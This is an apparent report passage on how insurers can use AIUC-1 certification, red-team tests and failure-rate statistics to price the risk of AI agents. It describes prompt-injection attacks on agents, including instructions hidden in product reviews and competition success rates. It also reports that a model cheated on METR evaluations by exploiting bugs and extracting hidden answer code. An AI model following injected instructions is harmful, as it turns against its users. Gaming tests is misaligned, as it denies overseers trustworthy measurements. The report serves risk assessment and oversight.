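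Tevora stresses that a policy review alone will never earn an AIUC-1 certificate, because someone also has to try to break the agent. Zeltser writes that documentation alone can satisfy judgment-based requirements in the Safety and Society domains. Both can be right, because the certificate as a whole depends on tests but some of its requirements do not. An underwriter pricing the risk of harmful advice, which belongs to the Safety domain, should therefore find out whether anyone tested the agent for it or only read the shop's policy.

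### What each kind of test tells an underwriter

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems on equal terms. AILuminate, for example, tests general-purpose chat systems for 12 kinds of hazard. It has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, according to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a page from MLCommons, the consortium that runs it. Half the prompts are public for practice. The official test uses the private half, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. Each system receives public grades, one overall and one for each hazard.

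This could help the shop choose a foundation model and help an insurer decide whether to look more closely at a change of model. It is much less useful for pricing the refund agent, because it does not test whether the agent knows this shop's returns policy or uses the payment tool correctly.

Trout and colleagues report that benchmark scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty have kept improving, but that reliability (how consistent and predictable agents are) has improved more slowly than capability. They think the worst incidents are becoming more serious as a result. An insurer that cut its prices as benchmark scores rose could be charging less for agents whose rare failures cost more. The pricing inputs they list include performance evaluations but not benchmarks.

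A performance evaluation measures how often the agent fails under the conditions expected in use. The shop might have the agent handle 2,000 randomly chosen conversations from last year again, using a dummy payment system. Staff then compare each refund with what the customer was owed. If the agent overpays in six conversations, by $35 on average, the underwriter can estimate how often it errs and how much an error costs. Trout and colleagues call such scores "quasi-actuarial" data, meaning that they can partly stand in for the claims history that insurers lack. But the sample may not represent future conversations. It contains few questions about a product the shop launched last week, and it can't show how customers will behave once they learn that a machine decides their refunds.

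In red teaming, testers try to make the agent fail. They might send a forged receipt, hide an instruction in a product review that the agent will read, or argue for 40 messages until it gives in. Suppose they obtain an improper refund in 50 of 1,000 attempts. The results show the underwriter how bad a failure can get, but they don't mean that 5 percent of customer conversations will end that way, since very few customers try this hard. If one attempt produced a $5,000 refund for an item nobody had bought, the insurer might set a lower limit, exclude refund fraud or insist on human approval for large refunds. Even a single success can be expensive if the trick is easy to copy, because one customer may post it online for thousands of others.

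AIUC-1's technical tests seem to be mostly of this adversarial kind. They are well suited to finding weaknesses and deciding what the shop should fix before anyone insures it. But the failure rate on adversarial prompts is not the failure rate among ordinary customers, and an insurer that used the first to estimate the second could set a premium that is far off. The premium could also be too low if a company did well on the tests but its attackers turned out to be more inventive than AIUC's testers.

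Chaos testing means introducing faults on purpose to see how the agent copes. The tester might make the payment system issue a refund and then return an error. A badly designed agent will assume the payment failed and pay again, perhaps several times. The tester could also cut off the foundation model in the middle of a conversation, or feed the agent an out-of-date list of orders. These faults happen without any attacker, and ordinary test conversations rarely include them. They also tend to affect many customers at once, so the underwriter can use a test of how quickly the shop notices and stops the agent to estimate how large one incident could become. Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing "where applicable", which would include an agent that moves money. Neither Schellman nor Fin lists it among AIUC-1's tests.

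### Comparison with other standards

An underwriter may also receive evidence from other AI schemes. ISO 42001 is the one most often paired with AIUC-1. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs STAR for AI, in which companies document their controls against a common list.

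| Scheme | What it examines | Measured performance | Revision | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A named agent and its operator | Tests at least every three months, with no public pass mark | Every quarter | Yes, for 12 months |
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The organisation chooses what to measure | Current edition from 2023 | Yes, for three years, with yearly checks |
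| NIST framework | How an organisation manages AI risk | The organisation chooses what to measure | First published in 2023 | No |
| STAR for AI | A company's AI controls | No set failure rate | Launched in 2025 | Self-assessment, with a higher level that builds on ISO 42001 |

Most published comparisons come from companies that sell or already hold one of these certificates. But Zeltser, who criticises AIUC-1 on other grounds, makes the same basic distinction. ISO 42001 covers the management system, not the agent's behaviour, and the NIST framework offers no direct route to a certificate.

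Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The certifier first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks whether it works in practice. An organisation could pass both stages without anyone asking its refund agent a question. The certificate still has some value to an insurer, because a shop with a good management system is more likely to notice and report a bad model update, and AIUC's adversarial prompts would not reveal that habit. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certificates for this reason. Neither can replace the other, and the insurer would still need a failure rate.

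AIUC-1 is revised quickly, so a new attack can appear in its tests within months, whereas ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years. But frequent revision also makes pricing harder. If the tests change each quarter, an agent that fails 20 of them in March and 30 in June may have become worse, or may have faced harder tests. To tell which, an insurer needs some tests to stay the same from one quarter to the next. AIUC could keep a fixed set alongside the new ones, much as AILuminate's official prompts are kept private so that they can be reused.

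### What a pass leaves out

Suppose AIUC certified only agents that fail at most 10 of 1,000 hallucination tests. If three shops applied with agents that failed 1, 10 and 11 tests, only the first two would get certificates.

The second and third agents differ by only one failure, which could easily be luck, yet the second can buy the insurance and the third can't. The first agent failed a tenth as often as the second, but the two have identical certificates. With the same 100,000 questions a year and $40 per false answer as before, the expected losses would be $4,000 for the first shop, $40,000 for the second and $44,000 for the third.

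An insurer that saw only the certificates would have to charge the first two shops the same premium. To cover their average loss, it would need $22,000 from each, before its own costs. The first shop would be paying more than five times its expected loss and might decide not to buy insurance. If it did, there would be adverse selection again, this time among certified agents, and the insurer would be left with the second shop, whose expected loss is nearly twice its premium.

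A pass mark also affects how hard companies try. The second shop might halve its failures with another month's work, but its certificate would stay the same, and so would its premium if that depended only on the certificate. If other shops reason the same way, many certified agents will end up just inside the limit. A premium that fell with each improvement would give the shop a reason to keep improving its agent.

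The certificate also combines results that an insurer would want to separate. An agent might score very well on protecting customers' data but barely pass on refunds. A policy that covers only data leaks should then be cheaper than one that covers mistaken payments. Failures also differ in cost. Two agents might each fail ten times, one by giving the wrong opening hours and the other by promising to replace a $2,000 television.

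Still, a pass can be informative when the agents that fail are much worse than those that pass. If uncertified agents typically failed 200 tests in 1,000, an insurer would do well to refuse them, even if it could not rank the rest. A simple result is also easier for the shop's customers to understand. Fin says that a certified company receives a full audit report that includes the detailed results, so an insurer loses that information only if it relies on the certificate alone. Trout and colleagues advise carriers to use such reports when underwriting.

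Trout and colleagues also propose a graded alternative, in which the industry would develop a rating schedule for agents. Their model is the schedule that the Insurance Services Office uses to score how well American communities can fight fires. It produces a class from 1 to 10, so a town with a slightly better fire service can earn a slightly better rating. A similar scale for agents would preserve more of the difference between the first two shops. Without evidence that agents in a better class cause fewer losses, however, the classes would still be guesses about risk.

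### What to ask for beyond the certificate

Before pricing the refund agent, an underwriter should ask the shop for:

- the full audit report, including which requirements the auditor considered inapplicable and which it accepted on documents alone;
- the number of attempts and failures in each kind of test, before and after repairs, and what the testers counted as a failure;
- how the testers chose their prompts, and whether any of them reflect the shop's ordinary conversations;
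- what each failure would have cost, such as the size of the refund the agent tried to pay;
- the settings in force during the tests, including how strict the grounding check was;
- the results of every quarterly test so far, and the repairs between them;
- the shop's records of real incidents and near misses, such as a wrong refund that a member of staff stopped in time.

Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than losses, but each company decides for itself what counts as one. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommended a common international classification of incidents and near misses, which would let insurers compare records across companies.

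The shop should already have most of these items, so supplying them costs little. It probably lacks a test on ordinary conversations, since AIUC-1's tests are mainly adversarial. On a $40,000 policy, an insurer can't afford to commission its own large evaluation for each client. It would be cheaper for AIUC to add a random sample of the shop's real conversations to the tests it already runs every quarter.

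## Checking the independence of the auditor and certifier

An underwriter who reads the audit report on the shop's refund agent relies on the people who produced it. If the agent paid out on a forged receipt, someone had to record the failure, reject a weak fix and, if necessary, refuse the certificate. Whoever makes those decisions can lose a customer as a result, and in the AIUC arrangement one company makes most of them.

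| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC, with advice from AI companies and corporate security chiefs |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the auditor | The company that wants the certificate |
| Collect evidence and write the report | The auditor, such as Schellman or Sensiba |
| Help the company fix gaps | AIUC |
| Run the technical tests | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
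| Arrange the insurance | AIUC |
| Pay claims | The carriers |

Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) describes how AIUC at first tested and audited agents itself, in a process meant to be "objective, repeatable". Since February 2026, Schellman (2026) and later auditors have collected the evidence and written the reports. This is an improvement because a second firm now has its own reputation at stake and could object if AIUC ignored a problem. But that firm neither runs the tests nor decides who gets a certificate, and it needs AIUC's accreditation to do this work.

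The auditors have commercial interests too. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor, "not as a consultant or advisor". It also sells ISO 42001 certification, security audits and AI red teaming, so a client annoyed by a harsh AIUC-1 report could move several contracts to another firm.

### Where the conflicts lie

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser is concerned that auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they audit. He has seen this weaken SOC 2, a common security report on software vendors, where some audit firms promise a "fast and easy" result. He is more concerned that AIUC combines so many roles, from writing the standard to selling the insurance. He compares this to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

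Zeltser credits the broader argument to Zack Korman, a security researcher who says that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. Korman also criticizes the wider field in *AI Certifications Are The Worst* (2026), an article in AI Cyber's *Winter 2026 Issue*.

AIUC founder Rune Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the company building the agent pays AIUC annually, and he agreed that the price runs from five figures into six. The company decides at the end of each year whether to certify again, so AIUC may lose a customer if it fails that company's agent.

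That matters more because passing and failing don't follow a mechanical rule. Kvist said in the same interview that there is no neat answer to how much testing is enough, and called it "a judgment call". Suppose the refund agent still falls for one in every 200 attempts to trick it after two rounds of repairs. AIUC could reasonably ask for a third round or decide that the agent is good enough. A certifier that wants to keep the customer can approve the agent without breaking any rule or even noticing its own bias.

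A different conflict arises when AIUC helps a company prepare for certification. Rajiv Dattani said that AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees when they began, and that AIUC worked closely with it to put the required safeguards in place and fix the problems that tests exposed. This helps a company with no security team, but it means AIUC tests and certifies safeguards it helped build, and would be partly responsible if they failed.

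The companies under assessment also help to write the standard. Kvist named Ada, Intercom and Cognition among its founding technical contributors, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) adds UiPath and ElevenLabs. Intercom created Fin, so at least three of these companies have had agents or platforms certified. They know which safeguards work, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own products already meet. AIUC balances them with security and risk leaders from large companies, such as JPMorgan Chase, that buy agents and would suffer from a lax standard. AIUC's ties to the model developer Anthropic are harder to classify. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, has invested in AIUC, according to Fortune (2025), and an Anthropic security executive advises on the standard. AIUC may have to test agents that run on Anthropic's models.

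None of this is evidence that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. No such case appears to be public, but an underwriter can't rule one out from the certificate alone.

### AIUC's reply

The podcast's host asked both founders about the comparison with credit-rating agencies. Kvist answered that an agency such as Moody's had nothing financial at stake except its customers' trust, whereas AIUC would lose money on a bad agent through the insurance.

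Dattani said carriers would tie AIUC's pay as their managing general agent to the underwriting result, which is the profit left after claims. If losses were large, he said, "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less". Kvist added that carriers would then refuse to work with AIUC and it would go out of business.

Dattani was describing a plan, and if AIUC has since signed a contract, it is not public. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, gives a somewhat different account based on unnamed media reports. It names the London insurer Beazley as a carrier that works with AIUC, and describes a commission on every premium, with a possible extra commission when claims are low. The difference matters because AIUC would keep an ordinary commission even if the agent caused a large loss. AIUC does not pay any part of a claim from its own funds in either account.

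### How much loss AIUC would have to bear

Suppose AIUC suspects that the refund agent is a bad risk but could justify passing it. If AIUC passes the agent, it earns a $50,000 certification fee and $15,000 from the insurance premium, or $65,000 in all. The carrier can expect $80,000 in claims it would otherwise have avoided. These figures are invented and leave out AIUC's costs.

If AIUC bears a share *s* of the added claims, it loses by passing the agent only when:

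*s* × $80,000 > $65,000

That requires *s* to be more than about 81 percent.

| AIUC's share of the added claims | Cost to AIUC | AIUC's gain from passing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $65,000 |
| 20% | $16,000 | $49,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| 81.25% | $65,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $80,000 | −$15,000 |

The second row applies to a managing general agent that receives a fifth of the underwriting profit, but only if there is a profit. If claims from other AI agents have already ensured a loss for the year, AIUC's profit share is zero and another $80,000 in claims cannot reduce it. AIUC would then gain the full $65,000 from passing one more bad agent, just when the carrier most needs it to be strict. Insurers can reduce this problem by carrying losses forward, so that this year's loss comes out of next year's profit share. It is unknown whether AIUC's carriers do this.

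The reply is stronger once later business comes in. Let *q* be the added chance that passing this agent costs AIUC its carrier, and *V* the value to AIUC of keeping that carrier. The condition becomes:

*s* × $80,000 + *q* × *V* > $65,000

With a 20 percent share, the expected loss of later business has to exceed $49,000. If passing the agent adds one chance in 100 of losing the carrier, *V* must exceed $4.9 million. Investors who put $40 million into AIUC presumably expect its insurance business to be worth much more than $4.9 million. But one chance in 100 may be too high for a single agent among hundreds. The carrier might not see the claims for a year or two, and would then have to work out whether AIUC had been careless or unlucky. At one chance in 1,000, *V* would have to exceed $49 million.

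AIUC's incentive to pass the agent also depends heavily on when it earns the certification fee. Kvist said that companies commit for a year once they know the price. If AIUC keeps the $50,000 whatever the result, it gains only the $15,000 from the insurance by passing the agent, and bearing 19 percent of the added claims would deter it. But the shop might leave the next year if AIUC refuses certification, so AIUC would risk losing the renewal fee instead.

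The reply is weak for companies that buy only the certificate. UiPath and Cresta announced certificates without mentioning insurance, and Dattani himself expects that many agents will need outside testing but not insurance. If one of those agents fails, no AIUC-arranged policy has to pay, so AIUC risks only its reputation, which is what Kvist said Moody's had at stake.

Even when an agent is insured, AIUC's profit share falls only when the carrier pays a claim. If the refund agent reveals customers' addresses and the policy excludes privacy claims, the shop and its customers bear the harm. A certifier whose only financial stake was in the policy would check for mistaken payments more carefully than for data leaks.

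Kvist is right that AIUC has a stake that the rating agencies lacked, at least for insured agents. The carriers can also protect themselves better than most bond investors could, since they can ask for every test result and stop writing policies. But on these figures, an ordinary profit share would not be enough without the threat of losing the carrier.

### Evidence from pollution audits

A randomised trial in Gujarat, in western India, offers the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The state requires certain industrial plants to hire an auditor who measures their pollution and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with 473 such plants for two years. About half continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the others, the researchers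 made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

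This applies quite directly to the firms that collect evidence for AIUC-1, because the client chooses them. It applies less well to AIUC's own tests, because a shop can't choose a more lenient tester within AIUC-1, though it could seek a different certificate. The trial also changed several rules together, so it doesn't show that either assigning auditors or repeating their measurements would keep them honest on its own. The plants also had a stronger reason to want a false report than most agent vendors have, because a regulator could punish them.

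### Evidence from credit ratings

A credit rating is closer to what an insurer needs, because it estimates the chance of a future loss. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. In 1974 S&P began to charge issuers too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after that change.

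When S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came in bonds where S&P had more to gain from higher ratings, such as those likely to bring larger fees. Ratings depend on judgment, so they could rise without anyone falsifying a measurement. AIUC also makes a judgment when it decides whether a repair is good enough.

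In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied the role of judgment in rating 916 collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by pools of loans and bonds. A leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger part of a security than its own model supported. The securities with the biggest upward adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. A similar check on AIUC would compare each agent's raw test results with the decision to certify it and then with its losses, but that requires results from before and after AIUC used its judgment.

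Competition can make the problem worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and less informative. AIUC currently has few rivals that certify agents. If more appear, a company that fails to earn one certificate could apply for another.

The rating agencies did not take a share of the profit from insuring the bonds they rated, so we can't tell from their record whether AIUC's profit share would keep it strict. The record does show that concern for reputation was not enough to keep the agencies strict, and Kvist's argument about losing the carriers relies partly on reputation.

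### Evidence from website seals

In the 2000s, many websites paid for a seal that vouched for their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) checked sites with and without seals against the results of SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for practices such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one.

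The explanation is adverse selection, this time among buyers of a certificate. Dubious sites gain much more from a seal than well-known sites, which don't need one, and TRUSTe did little to check who deserved its seal. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that held it were slightly more trustworthy than average.

AIUC-1 requires far more checking than the TRUSTe seal did, so there is no reason to expect certified agents to be worse than uncertified ones. Edelman's study is more useful as a warning about what could happen if the tests became easy. Vendors with the weakest reputations would then have the most to gain from a certificate, and an insurer that accepted it without question would attract them.

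### Remedies and what they cost

AIUC could fairly easily apply the Gujarat changes to the firms that collect evidence. It already accredits them, so it could assign one to each applicant at random and pay it a fixed fee from a common pool. Applicants could then no longer choose an auditor that knows their product or charges less. With only a few accredited firms, an auditor could also expect to be assigned the same client again, which would weaken the benefit of random assignment.

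Neither change would affect AIUC's own tests. A second firm could check those by repeating them with new prompts on a random sample of certified agents and reporting the results to the carrier. If each repeat cost $30,000 and the firm retested one in ten agents, the average cost would be $3,000 per certificate. Repeat tests would be less exact than pollution measurements, because an agent may answer the same question differently on another day, but they would still reveal a certifier that passed agents that fail many times more often than it reported.

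Outside accreditation would limit AIUC's authority over its own scheme. ANAB, an American accreditation body, oversees Schellman's ISO 42001 work. A similar body could check how AIUC decides to issue certificates and hear complaints from auditors who disagree with AIUC. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, bars certifiers from consulting for their clients. Under that rule, AIUC would have to stop helping small companies build their safeguards, and those companies would need to pay someone else for that help. Accreditation could also slow the quarterly revisions to AIUC's standard. AIUC's pilot certification with the AICPA may bring in some outside oversight.

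AIUC could also publish results without revealing how to fool any particular agent. Each quarter it could report how many companies applied, how many failed at first, how many it refused in the end and how the failure rates changed after repairs. If AIUC never refused anyone, outsiders could ask why, though this would not prove it was lax, since companies with bad agents may give up before the decision. Publishing would mainly hurt vendors with poor results, some of whom might decline to apply if AIUC named them.

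The most direct remedy would be for AIUC to bear a share of the losses, but a large enough share would need a lot of capital. AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million and has raised about $55 million. If it bore 20 percent of each loss, one claim for the full limit would cost it $10 million. At 81 percent, the same claim would cost about $40 million, most of what it has raised. It would also have to become an insurer or set one up. Dattani told the podcast that AIUC prefers to leave this to established carriers because they hold capital more cheaply and spread it over many kinds of risk. Carriers could instead hold back AIUC's commission for a few years and reduce it if claims are high. This would cost AIUC less and still put real money at stake, but a young company would have to wait for its income.

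AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* goes further and argues that governments should require developers of the most advanced AI models to buy liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind the risk assessment. The same reasoning suggests that carriers, who pay the claims, should choose and pay whoever tests the refund agent. The shop would still bear the cost through its premium. Carriers have conflicts of interest too, since one that wants to win customers quickly may accept weak evidence, but it would be risking its own money.

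### What California's new laws require

Legislators have begun to set rules for private AI auditors. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which a state department may approve up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. In most of these plans, the developer still chooses and pays its verifier.

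SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state designation for verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, and must consider whether a verifier has enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay the verifier a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing a verifier whose conflicts impair its independence.

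The payment rule would allow AIUC's certification fee, but it is unclear whether it would allow the insurance commission. The shop pays a premium only if its agent passes, and part of that premium goes to AIUC, so the commission arguably depends on the result. AIUC could answer that the carrier pays the commission for selling a separate product. The agency may have to settle the question if a certifier that also sells insurance applies for designation.

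Nobody has to apply for designation, and no company has to use a designated verifier. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. An earlier version would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. Under the version that passed, a court may treat an audit as relevant in a case about harm, but not as conclusive. Each designated verifier must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. Insurers could use these reports to learn something that AIUC has so far kept private.

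AB 1405, the second law, is stricter but starts later. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". They may not seek a job with the client during the audit, or take the work if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which examined an earlier version, reports that the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on it.

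The independence rule would raise the question of whether a certifier that earns commission on its clients' insurance is independent. But SB 813 uses "covered AI audit" to mean an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, it may not cover an ordinary AIUC-1 audit, which checks a private standard. Accountants who meet certain conditions are also exempt from some of the register's reporting and independence rules, because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. Schellman and Sensiba may qualify because they are accounting firms, but AIUC, which has more conflicts to manage, is not an accounting firm.

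## Estimating a failure rate from the tests

Even if the refund agent's auditor is honest and the underwriter has every test result, the underwriter still has to use the number of failed tests to estimate how likely the agent is to fail with a real customer. The arithmetic is simple, but it is valid only if the tests resemble the agent's real work, and most certification tests don't.

### What 5,835 tests could show

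ElevenLabs and AIUC say that tests like the 5,835 behind ElevenLabs' certificate produce "the empirical risk profiles insurers require". Neither company has said how many of those tests the agents failed.

Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for ElevenLabs, that the standard produces "quantified pass/fail rates". The counts therefore exist, but they aren't public, so any outside calculation from the 5,835 tests is only an illustration.

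Take the best case, in which the agents failed none of them. Assume also that each test was an independent, random draw from the conversations the agents will have. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing all *n* tests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The underwriter wants the highest failure rate that is still believable after a clean result. The usual choice is the rate at which an agent would pass every test only 5 percent of the time. When *n* is large, that rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

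3 ÷ 5,835 ≈ 0.051%

This is the 95 percent upper bound. Over one million conversations, it allows for up to about 514 failures.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. A common single best estimate adds half a failure to the count, so *K* failures in *N* tests give a rate of (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). With no failures, that is 0.5 ÷ 5,836, or about 86 failures per million conversations. Both the bound and the estimate rise quickly once failures occur.

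| Failures in 5,835 tests | Best estimate per million conversations | 95% upper bound per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 514 |
| 1 | 257 | 810 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 50 | 8,650 | 10,800 |

An underwriter who knows only that there were 5,835 tests can't tell which row applies, and the best estimates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 100.

An insurer may also want a separate rate for each kind of failure. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread equally over the 14 categories, each category had about 417. If the agent failed none of the tests in a category, the upper bound on its failure rate there is about 0.72 percent. For a shop whose agent answers 100,000 questions about returns a year, that would mean up to 719 false answers. Because any of the 14 bounds could be wrong, the underwriter would have to raise each to about 1.35 percent to be 95 percent confident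 that all of them hold.

The same problem is worse for UiPath, which spread its 2,000 or more tests over three products. If each product passed all of about 667 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.45 percent, nearly nine times the bound from 5,835 tests with no failures.

When an agent is retested after repairs, only results from prompts that the vendor has not yet seen can go into the formula. The estimate also depends on whether failures are counted per answer or per conversation. If each test checks one answer but a typical conversation contains ten, the agent has ten chances to fail, and the upper bound on failed conversations rises from 514 per million to about 5,100.

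### When tests differ from ordinary conversations

The largest error usually comes from treating the tests as a random sample of customer requests. AIUC's tests are mainly adversarial, while most of the refund agent's customers just want to know where their parcel is.

If the underwriter knows how often each kind of conversation occurs, it can correct for some of this. It multiplies the failure rate in each test category by that category's share of real conversations and adds the results:

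rate in use = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *w* is the share of real conversations and *p* is the failure rate in testing. Suppose testers run 1,000 tests on the refund agent, most of them attempts to trick it, and the shop expects one million conversations a year.

| Kind of conversation | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Real conversations a year | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
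| Attempts to trick the agent | 600 | 30 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Questions about returns | 300 | 3 | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 100 | 0 | 0% | 898,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 33 | 3.3% | 1,000,000 | 1,100 |

An underwriter who applied the overall rate of 3.3 percent to every conversation would expect 33,000 failures. The correction lowers that estimate to 1,100, or 0.11 percent of conversations.

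The lower figure is still unreliable because nearly 90 percent of real conversations fall under "everything else", which had only 100 tests. By the rule of three, passing all 100 is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 percent, or almost 27,000 failures a year. Another 10,000 attempts to trick the agent would not reduce that number. If the testers instead ran 2,000 ordinary conversations and the agent passed them all, the upper bound for "everything else" would fall to about 1,350 failures a year.

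The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 AI models. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7 percent of the time, those hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, and the overall rate was 12.7 percent. That overall rate would be too high for an agent that reads only what customers type and too low for one that mostly reads emails from strangers.

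### When many tests are nearly the same test

The rule of three also requires each test to provide new information. Suppose a tester writes one story about a lost parcel and produces 29 versions of it with different names and products. If the agent handles the first version correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly, so 29 passes provide much less evidence than 29 passes on independent tests.

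Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

effective tests = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of versions of each story. The correlation ρ measures how closely the versions' results agree, from 0 if unrelated to 1 if they always match. AIUC has not published how many distinct stories ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests used. If there were 200, with about 29 versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the tests would provide only as much information as about 387 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result would then be 0.78 percent, or about 7,800 failures per million conversations, instead of 0.051 percent.

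Attacks do overlap in practice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition with 41 scenarios, in which participants tried to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and against several families of models. A test suite with hundreds of versions of one such strategy would measure the agent's resistance to that strategy very precisely but provide little evidence about its resistance to other attacks.

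### What counts as a failure

Paying people to read thousands of test conversations is expensive, so testers often have another language model grade them. The grader's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose the refund agent actually fails six of 5,835 tests, and the grader catches all six but also wrongly marks one in 200 good answers as a failure. The grader will report about 35 failures, nearly six times the true number.

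Staff can correct this by reading the 35 conversations. Finding failures the grader missed is much harder. If staff read 300 conversations that the grader passed and find no mistakes, they can conclude only, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1 percent of the passes were wrong, and that limit is about 20 times the failure rate the underwriter hoped to rule out. A better check is to give the grader known failures and count how many it catches. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly advises testers to stress-test the instructions they give to a grading model.

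Some failures can be detected without such judgement. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged only what the agent told the user. The refund agent's tester can likewise check the payment log for wrong refunds and use the grading model only to detect false statements.

The failure rate also depends on the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues count 8,648 successful attacks. Participants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing how the agent responded, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The successes are therefore 3.2 percent of attempts or 12.8 percent of submissions. Both rates are valid, but an underwriter who compares one vendor's rate per attempt with another's rate per submission will rank the vendors badly.

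METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives an extreme example of how much a scoring rule can matter. In June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time.

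GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR decided to score such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
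| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same model and the same attempts. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

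METR was measuring ability and an insurer wants a failure rate, but the same difficulty arises with the refund agent. Suppose that in 1,000 tests it pays four wrong refunds, and in 40 others it refuses the refund but calms the customer with a voucher that the shop's rules don't allow. Its failure rate is 0.4 percent if only wrong refunds count and 4.4 percent if vouchers count too. For pricing, the vouchers should count as failures if the policy covers them, even if the certifier's rules treat them as harmless.

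### Agents tuned to the tests and attackers who adapt

A test set becomes less useful once vendors know it, because an agent tuned to those prompts will improve much more in the tests than in real use. The organisers of the 2025 competition keep their leaderboard of attacks private partly for this reason. Dziemian and colleagues plan to run new competitions regularly because fixed security tests go out of date. They cite research in which new attacks got past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero.

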